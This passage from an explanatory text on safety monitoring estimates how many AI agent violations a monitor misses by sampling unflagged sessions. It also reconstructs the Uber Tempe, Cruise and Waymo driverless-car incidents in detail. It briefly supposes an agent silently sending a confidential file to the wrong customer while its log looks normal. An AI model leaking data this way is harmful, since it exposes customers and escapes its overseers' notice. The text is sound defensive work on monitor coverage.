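Investigators examine every aircraft crash, so they usually discover when a monitor has failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 crash in South Korea that followed a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including the navigation system and the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The monitor had lost power along with the equipment whose failure made it most necessary. Counts of saves and nuisance activations do not include this crash, and without the investigation nobody would have known that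 the monitor was not working.

An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong customer may cause no visible damage. The customer may never mention it, and the log will contain an ordinary, successful tool call. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that incident collections depend heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over less noticeable ones.

The usual remedy is to review a random sample of the activity that raised no alarm. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions in a month. The monitor flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 50 violations. They also check a random 1,000 of the other 990,000 sessions and find no violations. By the rule given earlier for trials without a miss, the violation rate among unflagged sessions could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed violations, sixty times the number the monitor found. To show with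 the same confidence that the monitor missed no more than 50, the reviewers would have to check about 59,000 unflagged sessions and find no violations.

Few companies could afford to have people read that many sessions. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from sessions where a violation would do the most damage, such as those that moved money or sent data outside the company. They could also have a language model read the sessions, but if it resembles the monitor's model, it may miss the same violations. A person would then need to check some of the sessions that both models passed.

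## Accidents and outages in which monitoring played a part

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what a monitor received and how it responded, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. Three such reconstructions concern self-driving cars. In each case the software detected a problem but responded too late or in the wrong way, because it followed rules meant to guard against other dangers.

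### Uber in Tempe, 2018: a delayed response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and the following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

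| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle | none, outside the car's path | none |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates | none |
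| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |
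| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | operator takes the wheel |

The slight loss of speed before the emergency was for a planned right turn.

The radar detected the woman when the car was still about 350 feet (107 m) away, so the events arrived in good time. The condition was the first part to fail. The car would respond only if an object's predicted path crossed its own, and the software predicted that path from the object's earlier positions. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded those positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people who did.

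The action also failed. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, but the car did not sound an alert. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

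The car travelled about 19 m during the second in which braking was suppressed, but removing that delay would not have been enough, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that immediate braking within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit that Uber later adopted on how quickly braking could increase, 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

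An earlier trigger would have helped more. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the classification had already changed several times. If those changes had triggered braking at that point, a deceleration of just under 5 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. The car would also have braked for every other object that the software could not classify consistently, and the NTSB gives no figure for how common those were.

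Two backups were also missing. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off while the software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably shows the system at its best.

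The operator, who was the other backup, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video from its operator-facing cameras. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

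Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- It braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften a collision.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.
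- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, where the car must react to objects much further away.

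### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a misclassified event

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and published a redacted version of the review (Cruise, 2024).

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Speed of the Cruise car | What happened |
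|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The car hits her and registers a side impact |
| +1.78 s | 0 | The car stops |
| +1.83 s | rising, to at most 7.7 mph | The car moves off again to pull over |
| +3.8 s | – | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's motion |
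| +5.8 s | – | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | 0 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. To avoid it completely, the car would have had to request braking at the moment the woman landed in its lane. But according to Exponent, an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

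The event was the collision, which the car detected. The condition was where on the car the impact had occurred. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, while a side collision led the car to move to the outermost lane and stop there. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision detector detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car, and the car carried out the action for a side impact.

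A second condition also gave the wrong result because the car's map mislabelled the edge of its lane. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, so with a correct map it would presumably have stayed there despite the first error.

Unlike in Tempe, the changing classification of the pedestrian did not affect the choice of response, because the collision rule treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected the response unless the system also located them correctly.

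The rule that finally stopped the car was meant for mechanical faults. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classified this as a malfunction. A side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and traction control had reacted two seconds before the wheel-speed rule fired. A rule that stopped the car whenever traction control intervened just after a collision would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

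To prevent it, the car had to stay still after the first stop, which lasted only about 0.05 seconds. One possible rule is that after contact with anything that might be a person, the car stays still until someone has checked the cameras. The car would not need to judge which side was hit. The rule would leave some cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps, and it would need exceptions for places where stopping is unsafe. But an unnecessary wait usually does much less harm than driving over someone.

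California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the defect could make a car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car would therefore have passed a heartbeat test, and it might also have passed a comparison of its code with the specification. A test that placed a dummy on the ground in front of the car might have exposed the problem.

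### Waymo in San Francisco, 2025: overloaded responders

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed replies.

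The event was a dark traffic light, and the condition was that the car's software called for confirmation before crossing. Both worked as intended. The action was to request confirmation from a person and wait, which failed because too many cars sent requests at once. The next table combines the times that Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator with the city's records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

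| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| about 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
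| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the other 60 or so. Some stops had causes other than dark junctions, such as congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for those junctions.

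Any team with a fixed capacity builds up a backlog when requests arrive faster than it can answer them, which is why the trouble could start suddenly after hours of normal driving. Waymo has not published its staffing or response times, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, almost every car gets an immediate reply. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request waits seven and a half minutes. If requests then fall back to 10 a minute, the backlog still takes another ten minutes to clear.

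A team sized for an average day can keep up only if cars mostly need help at different times. A power cut triggers the same rule across the fleet, and many cars then need help at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately cannot choose that order.

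The backup, a Waymo hotline that the city can call when a car blocks an emergency crew, failed at the same time. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it that afternoon and evening, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response.

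Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo said the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

Fewer confirmation requests would have shortened the queue, but removing them entirely could cause new harm. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions during the outage, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signals. The blackout marking also has to be accurate, since power may differ from one street to the next.

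A limit on the waiting time would address the queue more directly. A car without an answer after, say, 30 seconds could turn away from the junction or park, if it can do so without blocking anyone. The fleet also needs a rule that stops new trips when the number of unanswered requests passes a threshold. This rule has to fire early because cars take time to leave the streets. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and most of the reports to the city came after the suspension, while hundreds of cars were trying to park or return to their depots. Stopping new trips too readily would strand passengers, but a short interruption is a minor harm compared with a delayed ambulance.

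### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented accident can prove that a failure mode exists. The Tempe crash showed that a car can track a person for more than five seconds without recognising the danger. Even without accident statistics, engineers elsewhere can check whether their own software discards an object's history when its label changes.

The Tempe crash reveals little about how often such failures happen. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if those trips were a fair sample, one fatal crash in 50,000 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. The sample is biased, since people examine this route only because the crash happened there. Uber also kept developing its software during the testing, so the trips did not all test the same system.

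Case reports are even less informative about how often monitors prevent harm, since nobody investigates an uneventful crossing. Waymo's accounts do not include how often the remote worker told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into danger. Without that number, we cannot tell whether Waymo's confirmation rule caused delays for almost no benefit or prevented enough harm that relaxing it could lead to deaths. The NTSB report also does not include how many needless emergency stops Uber's one-second delay had prevented.

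The available facts also depend on who collects them. The NTSB is independent and had Uber's data. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on data that Cruise supplied, and did not review Cruise's wider safety systems. The public version of Exponent's review omits most details of how the collision detector works, so outsiders cannot check whether a different threshold would have classified the impact correctly.

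First accounts can be wrong or incomplete. Within three hours of the San Francisco collision, Cruise's communications staff had drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, because they did not yet know that it had started moving again. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the figures three weeks later.

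San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is probably a large undercount, because staff were answering emergencies and had little time to write reports. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

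Any claim that a different rule would have helped, including those above, is also a prediction. Designing a rule that would have prevented a known accident is much easier than working out what else the rule would do. Engineers can partly find out by running a proposed rule on recordings of ordinary trips. Running the rule about unstable classifications on recordings from the 50,000 earlier trips in Tempe could have shown how often the car would have braked unnecessarily.
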